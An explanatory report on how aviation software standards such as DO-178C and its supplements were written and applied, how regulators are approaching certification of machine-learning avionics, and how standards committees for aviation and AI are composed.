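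Unit proof can also miss errors in how functions work together, because it covers one function at a time and uses a stand-in for any other function it calls. Suppose the limiter works in tenths of a degree and the function that calls it uses whole degrees. Both functions could pass their own proofs, and the control surface would still move to the wrong angle. When Souyris and colleagues wrote, Airbus was researching proofs that cover groups of functions, partly to catch errors like this.

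They also give a less obvious reason to keep testing. A new aircraft often has new computers as well as new software, and large test campaigns on the real hardware find faults in both. A company that replaced most of its tests with proofs might therefore find hardware defects later.

### Did companies benefit?

Airbus has used unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Its repeated use across these aircraft is good evidence that the method is practical. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the additional checks, largely because it makes maintenance easier. The evidence for this saving is weaker, because the article gives no figures for Airbus and its authors include employees of Airbus and of companies that make or support such tools.

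The business-jet maker Dassault Aviation experimented with formal methods on flight-control software to show that abnormal inputs could not break the program's internal assumptions. Its engineers had been doing this by hand, which took about one person-month per release. Setting up the automated analysis also took about a person-month, so Dassault saved no time on the first release but roughly a month on each later one. The savings came from replacing manual analysis rather than tests, which Dassault had never used for this task.

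NASA commissioned worked examples from Boeing and the avionics company Rockwell Collins in 2012. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller apply three formal methods to a two-channel flight guidance system: theorem proving, model checking (which explores every possible behaviour of a model) and abstract interpretation (which analyses a conservative simplification of the program). With each method, they produce evidence that could satisfy the verification objectives in DO-178C. They found all three useful, but the work was not a complete certification effort. Applicants can use it as a template, but they can't use it to estimate how much a real approval would cost.

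Formal-methods tools were another obstacle. NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* notes that they had rarely been qualified. Between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of the model checker Kind 2 and published the results for others to use.

*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* points out that, under DO-333, a company no longer has to justify formal methods as an alternative to the standard, which had been a large burden. This also applies in Europe, because EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises the supplement.

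Yet six years after RTCA published DO-333, few businesses were considering using proof for low-level verification because of its perceived cost, according to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017). The paper describes using formal methods to generate tests automatically, which kept the familiar kind of evidence. Besides regulatory approval, companies evidently needed qualified tools, people who could use them, and enough repeat work to recover the initial expense.

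### Who can stay with the old standard?

The FAA's 2017 circular lets companies with a good record keep using DO-178B procedures for new software. If the software uses one of the three techniques that the supplements cover, the FAA must also have accepted the company's way of using that technique on an earlier certified project, normally under guidance such as an issue paper.

This keeps the old case-by-case decisions in use for a long time. A company whose object-oriented procedures the FAA accepted in 2008 could still use them for a new program today without applying DO-332, if it met the other conditions. A competitor adopting object-oriented programming for the first time would have to use DO-178C and DO-332.

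The FAA also accepts some software approved under older standards. The original approval can be enough for a company to reuse a program unchanged, as long as the program has an acceptable service history and a high enough software level. The FAA accepts level 2 software under DO-178A, the 1985 standard, as equivalent to level B, but not to level A. A company can also modify an old program under the version of the standard that applied when the FAA first approved it, if the company has maintained the original plans and development environment.

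The FAA's circular sets no date by which everyone must move to DO-178C, whereas New Zealand gave builders twelve months to switch to interconnected smoke alarms. New requirements therefore spread mainly through new companies, new techniques and major changes to a company's procedures. Setting no deadline is reasonable for software with a good record, since converting it might not make it safer. But the companies that started using object-oriented programming earliest may never adopt improvements such as DO-332's substitution check.

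### Could the committee simply append new techniques?

While the supplements were still being written, some committee members argued that separate guidance for each technique would not be enough. In *Progress Report on Some Proposed Upgrades to the Conceptual Underpinnings*, Jaffe, Busser and colleagues (2008) argued that some of the standard's core vocabulary also needed rethinking, particularly "high-level", "low-level" and "derived" requirements. (Derived requirements are those that designers add during development and that don't come directly from a higher-level requirement.) Hervé Delseny of Airbus, a co-author, also helped to draft the guidance on formal methods, so the objection did not come from opponents of the supplements.

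Model-based development lends some support to their view. The same diagram can be a high-level requirement, a low-level requirement or both, and the tests a company must do depend on which label applies. DO-331 addresses this by introducing the idea of parent requirements, which works but leaves the old categories in place, so an engineer now has to understand both the original vocabulary and how the supplement adapts it. The committee rewrote the core's section on how software development relates to the design of the wider system, but it kept the division between high-level and low-level requirements.

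On balance, the committee's choice still looks sensible. Rewriting the vocabulary would have affected every company that used the standard, including those with no interest in the new techniques. With supplements, most of the burden falls on the companies that adopt a technique, and RTCA can add another supplement without revising the core document.

RTCA is now writing a supplement for off-the-shelf and open-source software. RTCA's *SC 240 TOR Rev 5* (2024) limits the responsible committee to this one supplement. RTCA's *FAA PMC Report* (2026) lists it as DO-395 and pairs it with a new FAA circular, 20-115E. EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* gives a target date of June 2026 for the European version, with a revised edition to follow a year later.

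This supplement may be a harder test of the design than the first three. DO-178C relies on evidence about how a developer worked, and the volunteers behind an open-source program may never have kept such records. With the models, classes and proofs covered by the 2011 supplements, people still write down what the software should do and then check that it does so. Machine learning fits this process less well, because much of a program's detailed behaviour comes from data instead of from requirements written by an engineer.

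## Can machine learning be certified for aircraft in the same way?

The FAA has already agreed on a method for approving one small neural network for aircraft. It could not rely on DO-178C alone.

A camera-based landing aid shows why that standard isn't enough. The FAA and the Swiss start-up Daedalean flight-tested vision-based landing guidance that used neural networks, according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*. Suppose a company wants to sell a simple version. A camera photographs the runway, a network estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and a display shows the pilot the result. The network makes each estimate through a long series of simple calculations. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers the network multiplies by, called "weights", until the estimates match a large set of images with known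 positions.

### The missing link between requirements and code

The company can easily write a high-level requirement, such as an error of no more than 5 metres. The code that runs the network is also ordinary, since it only has to multiply and add in the right order. But DO-178C calls for low-level requirements between the two, and nobody can write them because no engineer chose the weights. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024 concludes that the learned algorithm takes the place of these low-level requirements. Engineers can trace the code to the definition of the network, but they can't trace that definition to any higher-level requirement.

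Measuring code coverage doesn't help either. In the spoiler program described earlier, a gap in coverage revealed a missing test or requirement. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every image exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so one test can produce 100% coverage. One photograph of a runway at noon would give full coverage without showing how the landing aid performs at dusk.

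These difficulties arise because the company has no reason to expect that a network which handles one image correctly will also handle a slightly different one. With conventional code, the chain from requirement to program supplies that reason, so a few well-chosen tests can stand for many. A network with frozen weights gives the same answer to the same image every time, and the FAA describes such systems as fixed and deterministic. Even so, people often blame randomness, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems.

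In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, formed a joint committee on the subject, known as WG-114 at EUROCAE and G-34 at SAE. The committee first reviewed the existing software, hardware and system standards, and published the result as a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that the existing methods were not sufficient on their own. Gaps in the training data could cause behaviour that ordinary testing would probably miss and that designers and pilots might be unable to interpret. The FAA and EASA both endorsed these concerns, so their later disagreements have been about how to address them.

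### A new layer above DO-178C

The committee's remedy is a draft standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Unlike the 2011 supplements, which changed DO-178C's objectives, the new standard leaves DO-178C as it is and adds a layer between DO-178C and ARP4754B, the standard for designing whole aircraft systems.

This layer applies to a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee treats the constituent as "a single entity for assurance purposes". In the landing aid, it would include the step that crops each image, the network, and the calculation that turns the network's output into metres, but not the camera or the display. A company that tested only the network could miss a fault in the cropping step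 that shifted every estimate to the left.

Within that boundary the developer carries out "learning assurance", the counterpart of development assurance. The developer has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the constituent also performs well on inputs that were not in the training data. For the landing aid, the work might go like this:

1. The company defines the conditions in which the aid must work, such as paved runways in daylight with at least 5 kilometres of visibility, and the error it will allow.
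2. It collects images and divides them into sets for training, for tuning the design, and for the final test. It also checks that the images are correctly labelled and cover all the conditions.
3. It trains the network, freezes the weights and measures the errors on the test images.
4. It moves the network from the training computers to the much smaller computer on the aircraft. This may mean storing the weights less precisely, so the company has to show that the performance survives the move.
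5. It applies DO-178C to the code in the usual way, then tests the complete system.

The second step is easy to get wrong. At 30 images a second, a two-minute approach produces 3,600 images, most of them nearly identical. If the company divides its images at random between the training and test sets, the test set will contain near-copies of the training images, and the network will appear more accurate than it is. It would be much safer to keep every image from certain airports out of the training set and test on those.

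Taking 3,600 images from one approach provides far less evidence than taking images from 3,600 approaches. To be 95% confident that fewer than one approach in 1,000 has an excessive error, the company would need about 3,000 independent approaches without such an error. That is expensive but feasible. To support the FAA's guideline for a major failure by testing alone, the company would need about 300,000 hours without an error.

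According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a different complaint, that the draft standard concentrates on how developers work and gives too little attention to the finished network. At meetings with industry, the agency has asked for requirements and evidence on properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data.

The FAA has accepted evidence about process since the early 1980s, but it is right to want measurements as well for machine learning. The process behind DO-178C leaves a record of people reasoning about each part of the program, whereas even a perfect record of how a company trained a network contains no such reasoning about the weights. Measurements can't replace the process evidence, though, because they would require too many landing approaches.

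### What the first issue excludes

The first issue of ED-324 will cover only supervised learning, in which people provide the right answer for each training example. The network must not change in service. Its development assurance level, on the same A-to-E scale as DO-178C's software levels, can be no higher than C. Four versions of the landing aid show what this means:

| Version of the landing aid | Does the first issue apply? | Reason |
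|---|---|---|
| Shows the offset to a pilot who can see the runway | Yes | An error is at worst major, so the level is C |
| Steers the aircraft to touchdown in fog | No | An error could be catastrophic, so the level is A |
| Adjusts its weights after every landing | No | It keeps learning in service |
| Learns by trial and error in a simulator | No | Reinforcement learning isn't supervised |

The first two versions could use the same network. The limit depends on how much harm an error could cause, so it excludes most functions that would take over from a pilot at a critical moment, however accurate the network is.

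The committee also left out human factors and information security. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024) objected that the standards work covered unintentional errors but not deliberate attacks, and asked for the first issue to include security. This matters for the landing aid because someone might be able to mislead the network with a few painted marks on the runway while all its software worked as designed. The committee is now drafting a separate report on each subject, and plans one on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

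ED-324 is still a draft. EUROCAE gives a target date of 31 December 2026, six months later than the committee had planned in 2025.

### Europe writes general rules first

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems on subjects such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements apply to aircraft equipment only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules for AI used as a safety component. The company with the landing aid would therefore deal with EASA, as it would for any other avionics.

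How much AI this arrangement covers depends on the meaning of "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) says the term should include only AI systems that could harm people's health and safety or damage property.

EASA is turning the requirements into aviation rules in two stages. In November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers what EASA calls level 1 AI, which assists people, and level 2, which cooperates with them and can act under their oversight. These levels describe the human's role and are separate from the assurance levels A to E. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

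A second proposal will fit the general specifications to each field of aviation, and EASA had not issued it by September either. This may be the larger job, since the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, including those on pilot licensing, drones and airports. Even when a government extends an existing regime, it may have to change many documents.

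EASA publishes concept papers that early applicants can use as guidance. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, open for comment until 12 August, that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to level 3, "advanced automation", where the human may be elsewhere or absent. This goes beyond the rules proposed in NPA 2025-07, which stop at level 2. EASA can already consider individual applications through special conditions, but it said in earlier guidance that it would initially accept only supervised learning and nothing at level A or B.

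### The United States begins with individual projects

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for "learned" AI, meaning networks that stay fixed in service. But its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning warns that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Both statements can be true, because section 25.1309 doesn't prescribe how to build the equipment. The landing aid would need a new means of compliance under the old rule. The FAA says "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, may need new regulations, perhaps with repeated certification, and gives it a lower priority.

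For now, the FAA is learning from applicants through issue papers, as it did with object-oriented programs. Collins Aerospace used this process for a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper.

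This favourable account comes from the applicant's side, since Cofer, one of its authors, works at Collins. The approval shows that a company can complete the process. But Collins deliberately chose a level D function, and a pilot can ignore a poor altitude suggestion without much harm. The case offers little guidance on what the FAA would accept for a landing aid at level C.

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a memo on machine learning by the end of that year and to follow them with papers on particular uses in early 2026, but it set no date for advisory circulars. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. In June, the agency had submitted *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026) to a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation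 Organization. Most of the paper is about using AI to analyse safety data, but the FAA also asks other countries to work on a common framework for testing and verifying AI, which suggests that it doesn't yet have a settled general method.

The FAA's approach gets simple products into service sooner and produces experience that a committee can use. Companies will know more about what to expect under Europe's approach, once the rules exist. A company that wants to sell in both markets has to follow both approaches, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost of certifying twice could keep some products off the market.

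### Limiting the network with a simple monitor

Run-time assurance, also called a simplex architecture, lets engineers use a network that nobody can fully verify. Engineers add a simple monitor that checks the network's output during flight, and a fallback that takes over when the output is unacceptable. The monitor and the fallback are conventional, so DO-178C works for them.

In the landing aid, the monitor could use satellite navigation and a runway database to calculate the aircraft's offset. If its figure differed from the network's by more than 15 metres for one second, the monitor would remove the guidance from the display, and the pilot would abandon the landing and climb away.

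If the network makes a dangerous error in one approach out of 10,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors, an undetected error occurs once in 10 million approaches. The monitor's miss rate must be measured on cases in which the network was wrong, because a monitor that is usually reliable may fail in the same conditions that cause the network's errors. A monitor that used the same camera, for instance, would be useless when the lens was dirty.

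The FAA asks why, if the backup in these designs is guaranteed to be safe, it isn't used all the time. For the landing aid, the reason is that climbing away is safe but doesn't get the aircraft to the airport. The arrangement works when the fallback is safe but worse at the job.

It can fail in several ways, even if the monitor's software is perfect:

- **The error is too small to catch.** If satellite navigation is itself wrong by 5 metres, the network could be wrong by 20 metres without an alarm. The edge of a 45-metre runway is only 22.5 metres from the centreline, so an airliner with wheels 4 metres out from its centre would have one set on the grass. The monitor would easily notice if the network confused the runway with a taxiway 150 metres away.
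- **The alarm comes too late.** An aircraft approaching at 140 knots on the usual three-degree path descends almost 4 metres a second. If the monitor needs one second and the pilot and engines need four more, the aircraft loses about 19 metres before it starts to level off. Below that height the fallback no longer exists.
- **The monitor stops working when it matters.** Jamming of satellite signals is one reason to want a camera-based aid, but it would also disable this monitor.

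When a simplex architecture cannot work is one of the open questions listed in a study of machine learning by the aerospace research cooperative AVSI. A US research project from 2021 to 2024 assessed run-time assurance along with other techniques. Its final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. A monitor can reduce how much a company must prove about its network, but somebody still has to show that the monitor catches the errors that matter and leaves enough time to respond.

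### How much applies to general-purpose models?

Some of this would work for a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot. Its developer can freeze a version, test it on material outside the training data, and check that the released version performs like the tested one. An aviation regulator could also assess a single product built on such a model, such as a tool that summarises weather reports for pilots. The manufacturer would need a fixed copy of the model, because the FAA's approach requires every new version to go through safety assurance.

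Certifying a general-purpose model as a whole is much harder. Learning assurance begins with a statement of what the system is for and where it will operate, and the developer judges the data and the tests against that statement. For the landing aid, the statement covers runways, daylight and a limit in metres. People use a general-purpose model for purposes its developer never listed, so nobody can say whether the test data represents them, and there is no single failure condition from which to derive an assurance level. Developers also commonly train these models with reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ED-324 excludes. The programme for EASA's AI conference in September 2026 listed large language models as a research topic.

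Run-time assurance also works outside aviation where a simple check can detect a harmful action. If a company lets an AI agent pay invoices, a short conventional program can block any payment above $1,000 or to an unknown account and send it to an employee. But no short program can determine whether an answer about chemistry would help someone make a weapon. A developer might use another neural network as the monitor, but would then have to find a way to verify that network.

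Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, argues that aviation's requirements transfer to the documents that govern AI systems but not to the systems themselves. These documents include company policies and system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model. A reviewer can assess a document even if the model's answers vary, because the document stays the same until someone edits it. Zietsman would require each document to link its claims to evidence, define sufficient evidence, and state when it must be revalidated.

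Suppose a shop's system prompt tells a model to pass refund requests above $500 to an employee. Under this proposal, the shop would also specify how it tests that instruction and which changes require a new test. The retesting requirement is based on DO-330, which requires a company that changes a qualified tool to work out which of its earlier evidence is still valid.

The proposal is sensible, but writing good documents is easier than getting a model to follow them. Requirements are valuable in aviation because engineers trace the code to them and test the result, whereas a model may disregard a flawless prompt. Zietsman, who promotes a framework for writing better governance documents, also cites a companion study in which 37% of such documents fell below a quality threshold. A low score isn't evidence that the model behaved badly. The rule about validating again is probably the most useful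 part, because a prompt that worked with one model may not work with its replacement.

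## Who writes the technical standards, and how does that shape them?

Volunteer committees wrote the 2011 supplements and the draft standard for machine learning, and many of their members work for companies that have to follow the result. The FAA and EASA take part, but neither agency drafts the text.

### How a joint committee works

The committee that wrote DO-178C was called SC-205 at RTCA and WG-71 at EUROCAE. By 2004, both regulators wanted a revision, according to Elliott, and the two organisations approved the committee that December.

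They also gave it terms of reference, which list the documents a committee has to produce and the limits it has to respect. Pothon records that SC-205 had to keep the existing objective-based approach, consider the economic impact of changes "without compromising system safety", and tie each change to a documented need. If it wanted a different number of software levels, it had to report this to its governing body. The original terms also required it to "strive to minimize changes to the existing text".

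That last instruction caused an argument almost immediately. Brosgol and Comar reproduce an April 2005 message in which Michael Holloway of NASA warned that the instruction would probably keep the standard mostly prescriptive. In August, Martyn Thomas of the software company Praxis wrote that following a prescribed process gives little reason to believe the resulting software is safe. After what Pothon calls "many procedural discussions", the instruction was loosened to allow the changes that current practice required. But the committee still had to maintain backward compatibility, so its instructions largely determined the choice of "minor surgery".

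Membership was open to anyone. About 110 people took part regularly in 2009, half from Europe and half from the United States, and some full meetings drew more than 200. Participants came from aircraft and avionics manufacturers, government agencies, and companies that sell software tools. *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (Cofer 2012) describes the committee as a game in which all players are equal, "but some are more equal than others", and lists "Let me tell you about our product" among the illegal moves.

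A document went through these stages:

1. One of seven subgroups drafted the text, under one chair from each side of the Atlantic. Other members commented, and the subgroup had to resolve their comments.
2. The plenary voted. Brosgol and Comar give the rule as "almost-unanimity", and Cofer defines consensus as "I can live with it."
3. RTCA and EUROCAE held a public consultation, then approved and published the document.
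4. The regulators consulted the public again and decided whether to recognise it. For Cofer, the committee wins the game when the FAA issues its advisory circular.

In practice the second stage could take years. Elliott describes how the subgroup on object-oriented programming began by editing an existing handbook, fell into "substantial discord", and after two years was the committee's problem group. New people then abandoned the handbook and rebuilt the guidance around the theory of data types, which three compiler specialists brought to the group. The plenary passed the supplement in October 2009, but "revisionists" were still attacking it a year later at a meeting in California that was supposed to finish everything.

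A body above the committee gives final approval. At RTCA this is the Program Management Committee, and at EUROCAE it is the Council. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, the Council's members in 2025 included Airbus, Thales, Lufthansa, several air traffic services and EASA.

Regulators also sit on the committees that write the standards. The current software committee's 2024 terms of reference list an FAA representative, chairs from Collins Aerospace and the engineering firm Belcan, and a secretary from Boeing. RTCA's *WG 72 Plenary meeting joint SC 216 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that at a September 2025 meeting of the sister committee on aviation security, the FAA's representative reported on a forthcoming rule and circular, and EASA's reported on an update to its guidance that would include newer security standards. Committee members therefore have a fair idea of what regulators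 will accept before they finish writing a standard.

### Who pays for the work?

EUROCAE gets 48% of its income from membership fees, 28% from a European Commission grant, 11% from training and 8% from selling its documents. This income supports a staff of only 12, who coordinate about 5,000 experts.

The experts' time costs far more, and their employers pay for it. SC-205 planned two plenaries a year, each lasting about five days. For 110 regular members, that is 1,100 working days a year, or about five people working full time, not counting drafting or travel. Companies also provide meeting rooms. The security committee, for example, held a five-day meeting at Honeywell's site in Phoenix (RTCA, 2024).

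A large manufacturer or a tool company with products at stake can easily justify this expense, but a small avionics firm, a university department or a passengers' group usually can't. As a result, even a committee that anyone may join tends to consist mainly of large manufacturers and tool companies.

### The vote that RTCA overruled

Tom Ferrell, a consultant who also reviewed software as an FAA designee, helped draft SC-205's terms of reference. By July 2008 he considered the committee "fundamentally broken". He complained in *Perspectives* that it wasn't keeping up with changes in avionics and might produce documents that raised costs and harmed safety (Ferrell, 2008).

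His most specific complaint was about DO-278, a separate standard for software in ground and space systems such as air traffic control. The plenary had repeatedly voted to merge it with the airborne standard, but RTCA's Program Management Committee, urged by SC-205's own chair, overruled those votes and required two documents. Ferrell reports that the FAA's voting members on the management committee expected the two standards to diverge, because suppliers of ground and space systems were less mature and might be unable to meet the stricter airborne objectives.

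Ferrell objected that less mature suppliers need stricter rules. He also feared that avionics companies would demand to use the easier ground standard. Another reason for the decision, according to Pothon, was that some companies worried about how a merger would affect projects already using DO-278. Ground systems also rely heavily on off-the-shelf software, which had been the main reason for writing a separate standard.

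The fear about avionics companies seems exaggerated, because a company that preferred DO-278 would have to convince the FAA that the standard gave the same assurance as DO-178C. Ferrell's other objection is harder to dismiss, because a supplier's inexperience is a poor reason to ask for less evidence if a mistake in a ground system can cause a collision. The outcome was milder than Ferrell expected, though, since most later changes to DO-278 were meant to make it consistent with DO-178C.

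### Did the tool companies have too much influence?

Four years later, the complaint was that the FAA had done too little. *DO-178C: What's Next?* (Adams, 2012) reported that some participants thought tool vendors had gained an advantage, particularly in the supplement on model-based development. "I did not see FAA exercise a lot of control," one of them told Adams. Vance Hilderman, who ran a company selling DO-178 products and training, joked that the process was like letting children choose their own bedtimes, but he thought the documents had more good points than bad.

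The companies had an obvious motive, in a market that Adams put at $3 billion. If a supplement accepted simulation as evidence only when the tool recorded its results in a certain way, a vendor whose product already did this would gain an advantage, and few people outside the subgroup would notice. But the critics in Adams's article were mostly anonymous, and it doesn't identify a clause that favoured a particular product, so it is better evidence of distrust than of capture.

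Including the vendors' specialists also has a practical defence, which Adams acknowledges. The new documents dealt with the details of specifying and writing code, which these specialists knew better than the aircraft manufacturers or the regulators did. A committee without them might have written requirements that no tool could meet.

This is a good reason to let vendors draft the text, but someone else has to be able to spot a self-serving clause. The FAA told Adams that it knew of the concerns about the model-based supplement and intended to treat all applicants equally. Its demand for a detailed justification whenever simulation replaces a review is the kind of correction a regulator can make when it recognises a standard.

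Ferrell's and Adams's accounts are compatible because they describe different decisions. FAA officials helped decide how many documents there would be, which they could do from the management committee. They apparently had much less influence over the roughly 700 pages of technical detail, because that would have required specialists in every subgroup.

### What agreement leaves out

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) suggests thinking of the discussions that produce a standard as building a generic argument that a whole class of systems is safe. The standard then prescribes the evidence for that argument but leaves out most of the argument itself, so later readers can't examine it.

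SC-205 was supposed to fix this. Its terms of reference required a written rationale for every objective. The plan was to write it early, when it might have settled some of the debates, but according to Pothon it came too late to help. It appeared in a companion document, DO-248C.

Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, points out that the 1992 standard was based on industry consensus at the time, and that 22 years later nobody had published experimental data on how well it worked. Daniels cites Andy German's study of avionics code, which found no significant difference between levels A and B in the rate of anomalies that automated analysis detected. The extra work at level A may find faults that this kind of analysis misses, or it may find very few.

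Daniels proposed an experiment to find out. One team would verify an existing open-source program to level D. A second team would verify the same program to level C, then do the additional work for B and A, while the researchers counted the defects found and the effort spent at each step. Using the same program avoids a problem with comparing software on real aircraft, where critical functions also have more backups. The experiment would still need several programs and teams to be convincing.

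The missing data matter whenever a committee revises a standard. Companies argue that some objectives are a waste of money, and they may well be right. But Daniels warns that the industry could remove something important if it doesn't know why the standard works.

### A standard written by its customer

The UK Ministry of Defence, by contrast, wrote its own standard for safety-critical software in military equipment, Defence Standard 00-55. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) traces its origins to work inside the ministry in the early 1980s. In April 1989 the minister told Parliament that the ministry had to write its own standard because no adequate one existed (Hansard, 1989).

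The draft appeared in May 1989 and required companies to specify safety-critical software mathematically and prove that it was correct. Jones and Thomas report in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) that several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw it. The ministry issued it anyway, as an interim standard in 1991 and in full in 1997.

In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, Amey (2004) remembers company representatives lining up at the launch to say that the standard could not work, without suggesting another way to improve software. Amey thinks this was partly because managers asked their best programmers for advice, and those programmers had built their reputations on the old methods.

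The ministry made the interim standard mandatory for SHOLIS, a system that tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter manoeuvre is safe in the current wind and sea. According to Amey, proof found more errors per hour of work than conventional testing of individual units, and nobody reported an error during sea trials or initial deployment. A few problems emerged late, from requirements outside the mathematical specification, such as the need for the system to keep working while someone replaced a circuit board. The project refutes the claim that no contractor could use these methods successfully, though Amey's employer, Praxis, specialised in them, and other contractors might not have managed the same.

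Hamilton explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that in January 2005 the ministry revised 00-56, the companion to 00-55, to drop mandatory processes and ask suppliers for a safety argument instead. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete that April. Jolliffe (2014) writes in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that attempts to provide replacement guidance on software had proved "elusive" and that people kept downloading the old document, so the ministry decided to reissue it. The new version recommended civil standards, including DO-178.

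Daniels (2011), in *Thoughts from the DO-178C committee*, uses the two histories to ask whether standards should be aspirational or based on consensus, and whether a small team's coherence is worth more than a large committee's range of views. Judged by survival, the committee did better, since DO-178C is used worldwide and the ministry ended up referring its suppliers to it.

The small team was more ambitious. It demanded proof in 1991, whereas SC-205 allowed proof to replace some tests only in 2011, as an option that few companies took up. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists Amey as a member of the subgroup responsible. Consensus can also block a stricter rule indefinitely. Jones and Thomas report that large European companies repeatedly defeated attempts to make formal methods mandatory for the most critical software under IEC 61508, the international standard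 for industrial safety systems. This is a participant's account, since Thomas had argued for such methods in SC-205, but one would expect this result when those who would pay for a requirement can withhold their agreement.

### The committee behind the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which gives engineers little guidance. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

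The job of writing these standards went to JTC 21, a joint committee that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. They nominate the experts who draft the standards, and they cast the formal votes. A company takes part through a national body, and a multinational may have employees in several delegations. EU law requires the standards organisations to encourage participation by groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, but these groups have no vote.

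In May 2023 the Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, by the end of April 2025. JTC 21 missed the deadline. The Act became law only in August 2024, so the committee spent its first year working from a text that was still changing. It also couldn't simply copy international standards. The Commission's Joint Research Centre explained in 2024 that these mostly addressed risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

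In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public enquiry could be published without another formal vote. These measures moved JTC 21 some way from the SC-205 model towards the ministry's. They save time by removing opportunities to object, which is a drawback when many of the objections are about whose interests the standard serves.

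Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. The figure measures membership rather than influence. Measuring influence would require comparing successive drafts with the comments each company submitted, and the working drafts aren't public. Companies would also be well represented on any competent committee, since they build the systems.

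However, the argument that practitioners should write the standards because they know the detail is weaker for AI than for aviation. Everyone on SC-205 agreed that aircraft should not crash. By contrast, suppose a hiring tool recommends 40% of male applicants for interview and 32% of female applicants. An engineer can measure the gap accurately, but has no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable.

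The Commission has a check on the result. It can refuse to cite a standard, or cite it with restrictions. If no suitable standard appears, it can write its own "common specifications".

### Who does this for frontier models?

The Commission's request to JTC 21 covered high-risk systems rather than frontier models, for which the work is divided among several bodies.

| Body | Who writes | What it produces | Outside check on the result |
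|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop frontier models | Reports on testing and risk management | None |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Experts from national standards bodies | International standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI in an organisation | A government can decline to adopt them |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Government staff, after public comment | Voluntary guidance and test methods | Companies can ignore them |
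| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers | Evaluations of models and methods for testing them | Companies can ignore them |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, with about 1,000 participants | Commitments that developers can sign | The Commission assesses whether the code is adequate |

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to an industry committee. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and its members have the practical knowledge that Adams's vendors had. SC 42 has much broader membership, but a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI of any kind and does not specify which test would show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

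One advantage aviation committees have over these bodies is that investigators publish what went wrong when an airliner crashes, and competitors learn from it. Elliott, a Boeing engineer, used an Airbus accident in Warsaw as teaching material. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats only with one another, so outsiders drafting a standard can't use it. But aviation is much less open about defects than about accidents. Daniels doubted that companies would release the service history of their software, or even that they had collected it.

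The number of companies also matters. A clause that favoured one toolmaker in SC-205 had to get past its rivals, the aircraft manufacturers that would buy the tool, and the regulators. EUROCAE's Council even includes an airline. The Forum has only a handful of members, and on some questions they all want the same thing, such as a test that doesn't delay a release. Their rivalry doesn't protect against a weak standard that suits them all.

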